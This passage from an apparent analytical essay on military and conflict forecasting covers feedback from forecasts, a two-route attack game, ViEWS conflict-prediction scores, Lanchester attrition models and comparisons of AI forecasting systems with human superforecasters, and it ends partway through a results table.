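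Grunberg and Modigliani, and Herbert Simon around the same time, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose raiders would attack a depot on 60% of nights if nobody expected them. The commander posts more guards when the forecast is higher, so a forecast of *p* lowers the true chance of an attack to 0.6 − 0.5*p*. A forecast of 60% would be wrong because it lowers the chance to 30%, but a forecast of 40% would be right, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. An analyst who doesn't know this formula can still find the answer by repeatedly setting the forecast to the latest observed rate of attacks. The forecasts go from 60% to 30%, 45%, 37.5% and 41.25%, and settle at 40%.

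This works only because the raiders react mildly. Each change in the forecast changes the attacks by half as much. If the attacks changed by more than the forecast did, each correction would overshoot by more than the last. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a general version of this result, in which repeated retraining is sure to settle only if the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues note, the basic theory also assumes that people react to every new model as if it were the first, whereas an enemy remembers last month's patrols.

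Reactions can also make a good forecast look bad. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, the students graduate and the predictions look wrong. Similarly, a correct warning may lead a commander to double the guard, and the enemy may then call off the attack. The records will show a false alarm, and a tool retrained on them will give less weight to the signs that the enemy was planning to attack.

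### A game with two routes

A simple game shows how much a reacting enemy can limit even an ideal forecaster. An attacker can take a north or south route, and the defender can guard only one. The attacker gains 3 by taking an unguarded north route, 1 by taking an unguarded south route and 0 by taking a guarded route. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and neither side sees the other's choice before choosing.

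If either side were predictable, the other would exploit it, so both have to choose at random with the right probabilities. Suppose the defender guards the north with probability *q*. The attacker then gains 3(1 − *q*) on average by going north and *q* by going south. These are equal when *q* = 3/4. At any other value, the attacker could do better by always taking one particular route. Suppose the attacker goes north with probability *p*. The defender then loses 3*p* on average by guarding the south and 1 − *p* by guarding the north. These are equal when *p* = 1/4.

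This is the game's equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker gains 0.75 on average. It goes south three times out of four, even though the north is worth more, because the defender usually guards the north.

Imagine a forecaster who understands all this and has unlimited records of past attacks. The best possible forecast is still a 25% chance of north, every time. Its expected Brier score is

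1/4 × (1 − 0.25)² + 3/4 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.1875

The forecaster is perfectly calibrated but can never be sharp, because the remaining uncertainty is irreducible.

Suppose the defender uses the forecast to always guard the likelier route, the south. At first, the defender stops 75% of attacks, up from 37.5% in equilibrium, but the average loss is still 0.75 because every attack that gets through is now on the northern route, where losses are higher. Then the attacker notices and always goes north, and the average loss rises to 3. If analysts retrain the tool, it will forecast north, the defender will move the guards there, and the attacker will switch to the south. As long as the attacker stays one step ahead, a defender who follows the forecast always guards the wrong route and alternately loses 3 and 1. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply here because the attacker's choice jumps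 from one route to the other as the forecast crosses 50%.

The next table compares four fixed policies after the attacker has had time to learn them and the forecaster has had time to catch up:

| Defender's policy | Attacker's route | Defender's average loss | Brier score of the best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard north 75% of the time | North 25% of the time | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Always guard north | Always south | 1 | 0 |
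| Guard north 25% of the time, to match the forecast | Always north | 2.25 | 0 |
| Always guard south | Always north | 3 | 0 |

The defence policy with the lowest loss also has the worst forecasts. A defender who always guards the north can predict every attack but loses more than one who keeps the enemy guessing. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner would call this steering, which is one way to predict people well by pushing them into behaviour that is easy to predict. Steering is a bad choice for an army here, because the army's aim is to reduce its losses rather than to forecast accurately.

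Good calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful, either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm that can choose its forecasts partly at random can always find ones that stay calibrated however people react to them, even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes the reaction. But the paper also gives an example in which such forecasts are all very close to 50%. Their Brier score is about 0.25, the worst possible in that example, whereas a forecast of 0% or 100% would have largely fulfilled itself and scored 0.01.

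Forecasting an enemy can still be useful, because real commanders do not randomise perfectly. If the attacker goes north 40% of the time out of habit, the defender can always guard the north and cut the average loss from 0.75 to 0.6. If the attacker goes north only 10% of the time, always guarding the south cuts it to 0.3. These gains last until the attacker notices, which is a reason to use a good forecast sparingly.

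### Is physical law the real dividing line?

Physical systems can be unpredictable too, so the contrast Probasco and colleagues draw between physics and people is less sharp than it looks. Their example of irreducible uncertainty is a coin toss, and a coin obeys Newton's laws. The atmosphere obeys them too, but nobody can forecast the wind for a particular day a month ahead.

Human behaviour is often quite regular, though. Tanks need fuel, heavy trucks need roads, and soldiers have to eat every day. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that logistics and administration, both human activities, suit automation well because peacetime bureaucracy has given them clear goals and good data. Conversely, some things that obey physical laws are hard to predict because a person steers them. Radar can track a fighter jet from second to second, but its position in ten minutes depends on the pilot, who will turn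 if they detect a missile.

Three other conditions seem to explain these cases better: stable dynamics, good data and the absence of a reacting opponent.

| Forecast | Stable dynamics? | Good data? | Reacting opponent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind at an airfield tomorrow | Yes | Yes | No |
| Impact point of an unguided ballistic missile | Yes | Yes, once radar has tracked it | No |
| One's own fuel use in peacetime | Mostly | Yes | No |
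| One's own fuel use in a new war | No | Few comparable cases | Yes |
| An enemy's daily supply run | Until the routine changes | Partly | Yes, once someone attacks it |
| An enemy's route of attack | No | No | Yes |

Whether a system follows physical law is still a useful shorthand, because systems that do have stable dynamics and often have no opponent. Probasco and colleagues also require directly applicable data, so their rule is close to these three conditions. But a buyer who remembers only to trust physics and doubt people may put too much faith in a detailed simulation of air combat and too little in an accurate, routine forecast of how many boots a brigade wears out.

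Meteorologists can measure how fast small errors grow in a chaotic system and widen their ranges to match. A reacting opponent is a different kind of problem because, unlike chaos, it tries to make forecasts fail where failure would do the most harm. When the defender in the two-route game always guarded the south, every attack that got through came by the north, where the loss was three times as large. A tool's average error on past cases can therefore badly understate the damage its errors will do in use.

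### A column that may not set off

Many forecasts that commanders want are part physics and part choice. Suppose an enemy column would reach a town by dawn with probability 95% if it set off tonight. The 5% allows for breakdowns and bad roads. Analysts think there is a 50% chance that it sets off at all. The probability that it arrives by dawn is

0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%

Better maps and engine data might raise the 95% to 100%. The forecast would then move from 47.5% to 50%, and its expected Brier score would get slightly worse, from 0.249 to 0.25, because 50% is the most uncertain forecast possible. This data would not reduce the uncertainty about the decision. An intercepted order would help far more. The forecast would rise to 95% if the order was to go and fall to 0% if it was to stay, and the expected Brier score would drop to about 0.024.

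The 50% is also much less certain than the 95%, because it may be little more than one analyst's opinion, while the 95% can come from hundreds of recorded marches. Multiplying the two gives 47.5%, which is more precise than the evidence about the enemy supports. If the true chance that the column sets off could be anything from 30% to 70%, the chance that it arrives could be anything from 28.5% to 66.5%.

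The physical part of the forecast is still valuable because it shows what the enemy cannot do. A column with fuel for 50 km won't reach a town 80 km away by dawn unless it refuels. The physical part also matters more as time passes. Once a drone films the column on the road, the commander has evidently decided to go, and the forecast depends mostly on speed and distance until the commander changes plans. This is why an enemy's actions are much easier to forecast a few hours ahead than a few weeks ahead.

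### What military writers expect from AI

Some military writers hope for much more. The Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment" also includes hopes for near-absolute impartiality in political and military decisions and an end to the influence of the human factor. Probasco and colleagues took it from a 2023 bibliography of Russian thinking on AI and nuclear command, and it may not reflect official policy. The statement has some merit if read narrowly, because situation assessment is mostly about the present, and better sensors and image recognition do reduce doubt about where the tanks are. But even a complete picture of the present would not show what the enemy will choose next, just as each player in the two-route game knows everything about the situation except what the other is about to do.

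Chinese military writing in 2026 is often closer to the sceptics. In June the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published *辩证看待精确指挥*, an essay on precise command by 朱 and 蔡 (2026). They argue that more information cannot fully clear the fog of war and may create new kinds of fog. In their view precision is always relative, so commanders must be able to act before the picture is complete. A November article in the same paper, *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (解放军报, 2026), describes uncertainty as still present in every link of the chain of command, but better hidden.

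In a third, more hopeful essay in the newspaper, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革*, 张 and 孟 (2026) sensibly advise commanders to stop blindly pursuing certainty and to think in probabilities across all the actions an enemy might take. They also expect AI to identify trends in an enemy's behaviour, give early warning and correct itself as soon as new facts contradict it, but they offer no record of accuracy for such warnings. As with retraining, continuous correction helps only if the enemy adapts more slowly than the software. They also recommend distributing forces according to the probabilities of the greatest threats. This is risky if "threat" means only likelihood, because the defender who followed that policy in the two-route game lost 2.25, three times the equilibrium loss.

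In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay define prediction as filling in missing information from available data, and judgment as deciding how much each outcome is worth. They argue that, just as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter, AI that makes prediction better and cheaper also makes good data and clear judgment more valuable. They add that both may be scarcer in war than in business.

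They therefore sort military tasks by how plentiful the data are and how hard the judgment is. Logistics has plenty of data and clear goals, so machines can do much of it. Strategy has sparse data and contested goals, so people keep the advantage. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but need difficult judgments, so people and machines have to work together. The dangerous combination is a clear goal with poor data, and their example is a targeting error. The strike on the school in Minab seems to fit, if the press is right that the intelligence was outdated.

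Part of this argument is out of date, because language models now rank targets and draft plans, which involves at least some weighing of what matters. But Goldfarb and Lindsay's point about data still holds, since even a much more capable model would have no data on a decision the enemy has not yet made. The enemy can also use AI to find and break its own habits. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected adversaries to respond to good predictions by changing the problem, which would make wars longer and less decisive. The war with Iran fits that expectation so far, although one war is weak evidence.

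Goldfarb and Lindsay treat prediction and judgment as separate steps, but each affects the other when the opponent can react. Suppose the stakes on the north route rise from 3 to 9 for both sides. In equilibrium, the defender guards the north 90% of the time instead of 75%, and the chance of an attack there falls from 25% to 10%. So nobody can work out how likely an attack on the north is without first judging how bad losing that route would be.

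## How well do statistical models forecast armed conflict and the outcome of battles?

Armed forces rarely publish scores for their forecasts of an enemy's actions, but academics do for their forecasts of war. The best-documented system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (ViEWS), which Uppsala University leads jointly with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). It forecasts how many people will die in fighting in a given place and month, which is much easier to check than a prediction of what a particular general will do.

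### How ViEWS makes a forecast

ViEWS forecasts the number of deaths in state-based conflict, meaning fighting in which at least one side is a government. It makes monthly forecasts for whole countries worldwide and, in Africa and the Middle East only, for grid cells half a degree wide (about 55 km at the equator). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program compiles the death counts, mostly from news reports. ViEWS therefore forecasts recorded deaths, and deaths in unreported battles are missing from its data.

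The inputs describe past violence, politics, the economy, population and the environment. *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (Randahl and Vegelius, 2024) draws on 123 such variables for each country. To forecast six months ahead, a computer pairs the inputs for each past month with the deaths recorded six months later. It finds patterns in these pairs and applies them to the latest data. The usual output is a single expected number of deaths for each unit in each of the next 36 months.

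### A competition for full distributions

A forecast that gives only the average death toll can hide the risk a planner most needs to see. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but only the first could overwhelm a hospital. ViEWS therefore held a competition for forecasts that give a probability to every possible death toll. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes 24 entries from 13 teams.

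Most entries were lists of up to 1,000 possible death tolls per unit, where the share of the list with a given toll is the probability of that toll. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) built its lists from two models. One estimates the chance of any deaths in a grid cell, and the other estimates how many people would die if anyone did. If the chance of any deaths is 3%, the list contains 970 zeros and 30 tolls from the second model.

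The organisers compared the entries with very simple forecasts. One always predicts zero deaths. Another repeats the latest month's death toll with random variation. A third, which they call Conflictology, treats a country's last 12 months as 12 equally likely outcomes. If nobody died in nine of those months, it gives every month of the coming year a 75% chance of zero deaths. A fourth draws from 20 years of worldwide records.

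The main score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), measures how far, in deaths, a forecast distribution is from the actual toll. Lower scores are better. When the forecast is a single number, the score is the size of the difference between that number and the toll, so the always-zero forecast's average score is the average number of deaths per country per month. Two other scores reward forecasts that put high probability on roughly the right toll and give narrow 90% ranges that contain it.

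The organisers tested the entries on 2018 to 2023, with data only up to the October before each year. These are some of the country-level results that Randahl and Vegelius reported:

| Forecast | Basis | CRPS | Better than 12-month history on all three scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeFinder | Past conflicts that rose and fell in a similar way | 44.9 | No |
| Observed Markov model | Chances of moving between peace, escalation, war and de-escalation | 45.9 | Yes |
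| ConflictForecast | Past violence and news topics | 47.5 | Yes |
| 12-month history | The country's own last 12 months | 49.4 | – |
| 20-year history | All countries' last 20 years | 56.2 | No |
| Always zero | Nothing | 56.8 | No |
| Latest month | The latest month's toll | 158.2 | No |

The simple 12-month history had a 13% lower error than the always-zero forecast, which was most of the 21% reduction that the best entry achieved. The best entry's error was 9% lower than that of the 12-month history. Only six of the 16 entries in this ranking beat the 12-month history on the main score, and only two beat it on all three scores. Complexity could also make forecasts much worse. Three entries assigned some probability to such absurdly high death tolls that their average errors ranged from 1.6 million to 44 million deaths.

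A few wars have a large effect on these scores, so a model could rank high by getting one war right. The 12-month history had an error of 9 deaths in 2019 and 124 in 2022, when the wars in Ethiopia and Ukraine were at their deadliest for the period. The latest-month forecast did worst in 2023, with an error of 679, presumably because it projected the deaths of October 2022 through the whole year, even though the war in northern Ethiopia ended in November 2022. In the live year, from August 2024 to July 2025, Ukraine had 57,166 recorded deaths, more than three times as many as any other country, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025).

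The live test covered July 2024 to June 2025, and the teams had to submit their forecasts before it began. In February 2025, PRIO reported that Conflictology was leading at both the country and the grid level. At the country level, the observed Markov model was close behind, followed by a model from Patrick Brandt of the University of Texas at Dallas. Brandt's model appears to be the same one that scored 132 in the earlier test years, more than twice the error of always predicting zero. This large change in rank suggests that neither test is long enough to identify the best model with much confidence.

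Mittermaier and colleagues added in a March 2026 revision that their models had ranked first among all grid-level entries in the live year. That ranking only compares entries with each other, so it is still unclear whether the models beat Conflictology. In each of the six earlier years, their main model beat the best of the simple forecasts by 0.3% to 10%. They simulated forecasts of varying quality to test whether such small gaps matter. In the simplest version, their average lead was roughly equivalent to placing an extra 3 to 4% of the violent cells correctly. This looks like a real improvement, but not one that would transform planning.

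### Where fighting continues and where it begins

Suppose 26 of 200 countries have fighting this month, and next month it stops in one of them and starts in another country. A forecast of no change is right about 198 countries, or 99%, but misses both changes. The proportions are realistic, since 87% of country-months in the ViEWS data have no deaths. At the grid level, the figure is above 99%.

The same problem affects more sophisticated scores. Mittermaier and colleagues ranked their main model against five simple forecasts in each country. Averaged over all countries, it came fifth out of six on the CRPS, and a forecast of permanent peace came first. Their model always assigns a small probability to violence, which slightly worsens its score in every country where none occurs. When they counted only countries with some violence in the year, their model came first. *Next-Generation Conflict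 Forecasting* (2025) similarly found that a forecast of no change was competitive on the Brier score but did much worse on a measure that gives no credit for correctly predicting an absence of violence.

Models in an earlier ViEWS competition directly forecast changes in the number of deaths. On common measures, most of them were less accurate than a forecast of no change. PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition* describes great progress in predicting that war or peace will continue, but says that even sophisticated models still miss escalations, de-escalations and the sudden spread of conflict to new regions.

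Wars are easier to forecast once they have started because violence tends to cause more violence. Chadefaux and Schincariol (2025), in *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization*, attribute this to retaliation and the time armies need to replace losses and plan their next attack. Recent deaths are therefore a good predictor of deaths in the next month. They tested models for about 50 countries from 2018 to 2024 and found that models using only past violence did at least as well as models that also used national income, population, type of government and ethnic divisions. These other factors may help explain why one country is more prone to war than another, but they change slowly and are nearly the same in the month before a war as they were two years earlier.

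Chadefaux and Schincariol included only countries with at least 50 months of recorded deaths, so their study can't show how to predict a new war. Mittermaier and Gottwick (2026), in *The Role of Theory in Conflict Prediction*, found much the same pattern for communal violence in West Africa. Data on the environment and on governance improved a model that had no data on past violence, but made no real difference once they added past violence. They also note that past violence cannot predict newly emerging conflict, where a warning would be most valuable.

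A long peace gives a model almost nothing to learn from, which Mueller (2021) calls the hard problem in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*. If a country has had 240 peaceful months in a row, a model that only counts past changes will estimate the chance of war at zero. But if the true chance were 1.25% a month, or 14% over a year, 240 peaceful months would still happen about 5% of the time, so even twenty years of peace cannot rule out a substantial risk. Basarkar, Kendall and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Forecasting via Conformal Prediction for Markov Processes*, treat such unbroken histories, which are common in their data, as a special problem case.

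Models can use data from other countries and neighbouring areas, which helps them identify dangerous places but not dangerous months. Mittermaier and colleagues' model put the chance of violence at less than 1% in a grid cell in Cameroon near the Nigerian border, where many people died. Elsewhere it correctly raised the risk around an existing war zone, but didn't identify which cells would have fighting. A staff officer could use such a forecast to decide where to store medical supplies, but not when to put a garrison on alert.

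News reports may improve forecasts because they change faster than economic data and can show tension before anyone dies. ConflictForecast, one of the two entries that beat the 12-month history on all three scores, combines past violence with 15 topics extracted from a large collection of news. Mittermaier and Gottwick consider news text the most promising source of further progress, and language models can use far more of its content than topic counts capture.

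### How far ahead the forecasts stay useful

ViEWS publishes forecasts for three years ahead, but most of the evidence for their usefulness covers shorter periods. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) tests ShapeFinder over six-month periods. It argues that three months may be too short for a warning system, and that twelve months is probably too far ahead to predict reliably how a conflict will develop. This is a judgment about the best trade-off, not a measured limit. Chadefaux and Schincariol found that past violence predicted conflict as well as richer models did one, three and six months ahead, though the forecasts were not necessarily equally accurate over all three periods.

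Over a full year, Mittermaier and colleagues' models were more accurate than simple forecasts based on past violence, with the last prediction reaching 14 months beyond the data. But the predictions rarely rose and fell with the actual violence, so much of their accuracy a year ahead probably came from identifying which places were dangerous.

Forecasts that a long war will continue can hold up for even longer. Hegre (2020) forecast near-constant conflict in Nigeria, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of Congo from January 2020 to December 2022, and fighting did continue in all three. The same forecasts showed some signs of falling risk in Mozambique, but insurgents captured the port of Mocímboa da Praia there in August 2020. One such case can't prove a probability wrong, but it is consistent with continued fighting over three years being much easier to predict than an escalation in the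 next few months.

For these reasons, Mittermaier and Gottwick recommend using conflict forecasts as risk assessments rather than concrete predictions. The data also arrive late. For the live year, the teams had to forecast July 2024 with data that ended in April, and an invasion can begin within that gap.

### A simple model of attrition

Commanders also want to know who would win a battle, and with what losses. Combat models project the losses in a battle, while campaign models combine many battles, movements and supply runs to project whether a plan would succeed. Many of these models contain a rule for attrition, the rate at which each side loses soldiers or equipment.

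Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, proposed the best-known rule during the First World War. Call the two sides Blue and Red, with *B* and *R* soldiers still fighting. Each Blue soldier puts *b* enemies out of action per hour, and each Red soldier puts *r* enemies out of action. The two sides then shrink at these rates:

d*B*/d*t* = −*rR*  d*R*/d*t* = −*bB*

It follows that *bB*² − *rR*² stays constant throughout the battle. The rule is called the square law because a side's strength depends on the square of its numbers but only on the first power of its skill. If 1,000 Blue soldiers fight 800 equally skilled Red soldiers to the end, the number of Blue survivors is

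√(1,000² − 800²) = 600

If the two sides are equally skilled, Blue loses 400 soldiers and Red loses all 800. If Red is 50% more skilled, Blue still wins but has only 200 survivors. If Red is 60% more skilled, Red wins with about 120 survivors. A small error in estimating the enemy's skill can therefore change the predicted winner. Skill here includes training, morale and leadership, which aerial reconnaissance cannot measure.

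The rule assumes that every soldier can see and hit every enemy, and that soldiers shift their fire at once from the fallen to those still standing. It also assumes that skill never changes and that nobody takes cover, brings up reserves, surrenders or runs away. If both sides instead fire blindly into an area, their losses also depend on how many targets are in it. Lanchester's linear law covers this case, and under it Blue would beat an equally skilled Red with only 200 survivors instead of 600.

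Analysts still disagree about such rules. In *Combat Modeling Issues*, Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver complain that people too often argue about labels such as "Lanchester models" and use them as litmus tests.

A model like this can also produce a chance of success. Suppose a planner thinks Red is between one and two times as skilled as Blue, with every value in that range equally likely. Blue wins under the square law as long as Red is less than 1.56 times as skilled, so the model gives Blue a 56% chance. If the planner assumes Red is at most 1.5 times as skilled, the chance becomes 100%. The 56% comes from the planner's guess about the enemy rather than from a record of past forecasts, although on a screen it would look just like a 56% chance of rain.

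### Models built on sand

Modellers could test their projections against historical records of many battles, but a 2022 systematic review by Minguela-Castro and colleagues found that they seldom do. Similar complaints go back decades. In 1975 John Stockfish, writing for the US research organisation RAND, called for a major shift of talent from building models to empirical work, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017). In *The Base of Sand Problem*, a RAND paper first circulated in draft in 1990, Davis and Blumenthal argued that many of the Pentagon's models lacked a sound foundation, and that it was paying for better modelling technology while neglecting whether the models' contents were true.

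The Dupuy Institute, a US organisation that studies historical combat, is one of the few to have run such a test. *Validating A Combat Model* (2019) describes how in 1996 the Institute compared its own battalion-level model with 76 engagements from the First World War, the Second World War and later conflicts. The analysts ran the model twice for each battle, first assuming that both sides were equally effective. From the result they estimated how effective each side had really been, and they used that estimate in the second run. Only the first run resembles a forecast, because the second relies on information about the troops that a commander could learn only from the battle's outcome.

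The Institute also published the model's failures, which included eight modern battles. At Tu-Vu in Vietnam, the model predicted a win for the defenders, but the Viet Minh attackers won. It still predicted the wrong winner after the analysts raised the attackers' effectiveness by 20%. According to the Institute, the 420 defenders lost 250 men and the 7,000 attackers lost 1,200, while the model predicted losses of 140 for the defenders and 208 for the attackers. In the model, the attackers gave up at far lower losses than they accepted in the real battle.

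A writer for the Institute said in *Combat Adjudication* (2019) that they knew of no other major validation effort in the previous 25 years. The Institute has an interest in presenting its own model as the exception, but RAND and the 2022 review make similar complaints.

The 1991 Gulf War was a more public test. Before it began, several analysts, some using computer models, estimated how many Americans would die in it, and most of the estimates were far too high. The Institute's list of articles includes a newspaper column from the end of the war headlined "Most Experts Really Blew It This Time". The political scientist John Mearsheimer was an exception. Two days before the air campaign started, he predicted a decisive American victory.

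### Can an unvalidated model still help?

The Dupuy Institute acknowledged that a December 2018 article on combat modelling by the analysts Alt, Morey and Larimer was partly a rebuttal of its criticism. The usual defence of combat models is that they are meant to aid planning rather than predict battles. Building a model makes planners write down their assumptions, and the model tracks fuel and distances and shows which unknowns matter most. Even a very abstract model can do some of this. In *A theoretical analysis of complex armed conflicts* (2022), Rinaldi, Gragnani and colleagues found that wars in their model became turbulent when groups recruited according to the damage they inflicted on the enemy. They concluded that conflicts with such groups are likely to be hard to forecast, which is useful to know even if the model cannot forecast any particular war.

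This defence works only if people treat the output as a set of conditions, not a forecast. Hillestad, Bennett and Moore (1996), in *Modeling for Campaign Analysis*, recommended using a set of different models instead of one "supermodel", opening them to critical peer review, and teaching decision-makers about their limits. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, urged modellers to deal with uncertainty from the outset and to include factors such as morale, even though critics think this makes models less rigorous.

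In the battle between 1,000 Blue and 800 Red soldiers, Blue wins under the square law unless Red is more than 1.56 times as skilled. Under the linear law, the limit is 1.25. A planner who runs both can tell the commander that Blue should win if Red is less than 1.25 times as skilled and lose if Red is more than 1.56 times as skilled. Between those limits, the outcome depends on whether the troops can see what they are shooting at. This is more useful than the 56%, and it gives the intelligence staff something specific to find out. But the forecast still depends on the two laws, and both are wrong if Red's soldiers run away after the first hour.

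## Can language models forecast what states will do better than people can?

Models that extrapolate from past violence are poor at forecasting new wars. A language model can also use the latest speeches, troop movements and diplomatic leaks to estimate the probability that one state will attack another. Human analysts do much the same, so researchers can ask both identical questions and compare their scores, though the result depends heavily on which humans take part.

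### How well officials judge probabilities

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners who were taking courses at four defence colleges. Each participant judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true, which gave more than 60,000 judgments. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

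When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true only 57% of the time. When they gave it a 10% chance, it was true 32% of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The Brier score punishes this heavily. A forecast of 90% for events that happen 57% of the time scores, on average,

0.57 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.43 × (0.9 − 0)² ≈ 0.354

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. A calibrated forecast of 57% would score 0.245.

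On the whole, the officials gave true statements higher probabilities than false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of what they knew, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had made every estimate less certain. They also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they saw was true. Friedman asked some officials, for example, for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110%.

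Some of this overconfidence is easy to correct. Randomly chosen officials who spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). They still did worse than they would have by answering 50% to every question. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

### Why finished analysis can err the other way

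Mandel and Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by the Middle East Division of the Canadian Intelligence Secretariat. Friedman reports that they found the forecasts systematically underconfident. An underconfident analyst might give a 70% chance to events that happen 85% of the time.

Both findings can be right. Friedman's officials answered survey questions on a wide range of topics from intuition, while the Canadian analysts wrote intelligence reports on one region and could gather evidence first. The choice of questions probably matters too, because a survey writer can pick statements that are hard to judge, while a specialist's reports may contain many forecasts that the specialist finds easy.

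Professional pressure is another possible cause. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, note that intelligence agencies train analysts to beware of overconfidence but pay almost no attention to underconfidence. They worry that analysts respond by hedging everything, which leaves decision-makers with less information than the analysts have.

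An agency has to score its own forecasts before it tries to correct them. If analysts give a 70% chance to events that happen 85% of the time, their average Brier score is 0.15. If training against overconfidence leads them to say 60% instead, the score worsens to 0.19.

Smaller studies that Friedman cites also had mixed results, so there is no single "human expert" score to compare a language model against. Miller found that 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in US intelligence estimates were overconfident at first and improved over time. Stastny and Lehner found that 99 forecasts by US analysts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

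### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Most comparisons with AI use a much stronger human group, the "superforecasters". The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting checkable predictions from political experts and concluded in 2005 that they barely beat chance. He later identified a small group who forecast consistently well and called them superforecasters (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

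Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of conflict events. The other half are "market questions" from public forecasting sites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. The main score is

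(1 − √Brier score) × 100

with an adjustment for how hard the questions were. A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. In October 2026 Harford gave these figures:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench score | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | about 0.15 |

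The specialised systems combine ordinary language models with extra software. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026, reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. For Cassi's system the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap this large about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results are consistent with equal skill,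 but also with a modest human lead.

### Is the comparison fair?

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous writer, reports that 39 superforecasters made their only set of forecasts for this contest on 21 July 2024. AI systems answer new questions every round, and the Institute estimates how well the superforecasters would have done on them. It acknowledges that these estimates become less reliable over time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

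Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those 39 people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but how the test was run matters more than who described it. If teamwork helps as much as Good Judgment thinks, the 2024 score understates what a human team can do.

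Many of the questions also have little to do with statecraft. Good Judgment lists "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" among the market questions, though anyone with climate records can answer it well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, published in February 2026, in which many forecasters said that AI does well on weather, sport and finance but struggles with geopolitical questions where data are sparse. AI systems have improved since then, and Cassi's system has overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, which more often require judgment about one-off events.

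The most awkward problem is that a forecaster can score quite well on market questions by repeating the market price. Every market question comes with this price, which is the crowd's estimate from ten days before the forecast is due. One older model, GPT-4.5, produced forecasts that correlated 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus calculated that repeating the price would score 70.9 on market questions, and found that 442 of 527 forecasters did significantly worse. Cassi's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Both probably added information beyond the price, though the evidence is weak after allowing for the 527 tests.

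The superforecasters saw the prices too, so this doesn't favour either side. But it means the score mostly measures the ability to improve on a crowd's estimate. ForecastBench also runs some simple models of its own with and without the price. On market questions, they score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%.

### Metaculus: the same questions at the same time

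The forecasting site Metaculus avoids comparing AI bots against an old human baseline. It gives professional forecasters and bots the same questions in the same week and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament, in which ten professionals and the ten best bots answered 99 shared questions. The professionals have three days for each question, and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half.

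The site combines each side into a team and compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

Zero means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. In spring the bots scored −1.25. The result for the summer came out on 1 December in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and it was closer still:

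| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' forecast where professionals gave the outcome 60% | Statistically significant human win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer to autumn (Q3) 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% | Yes |
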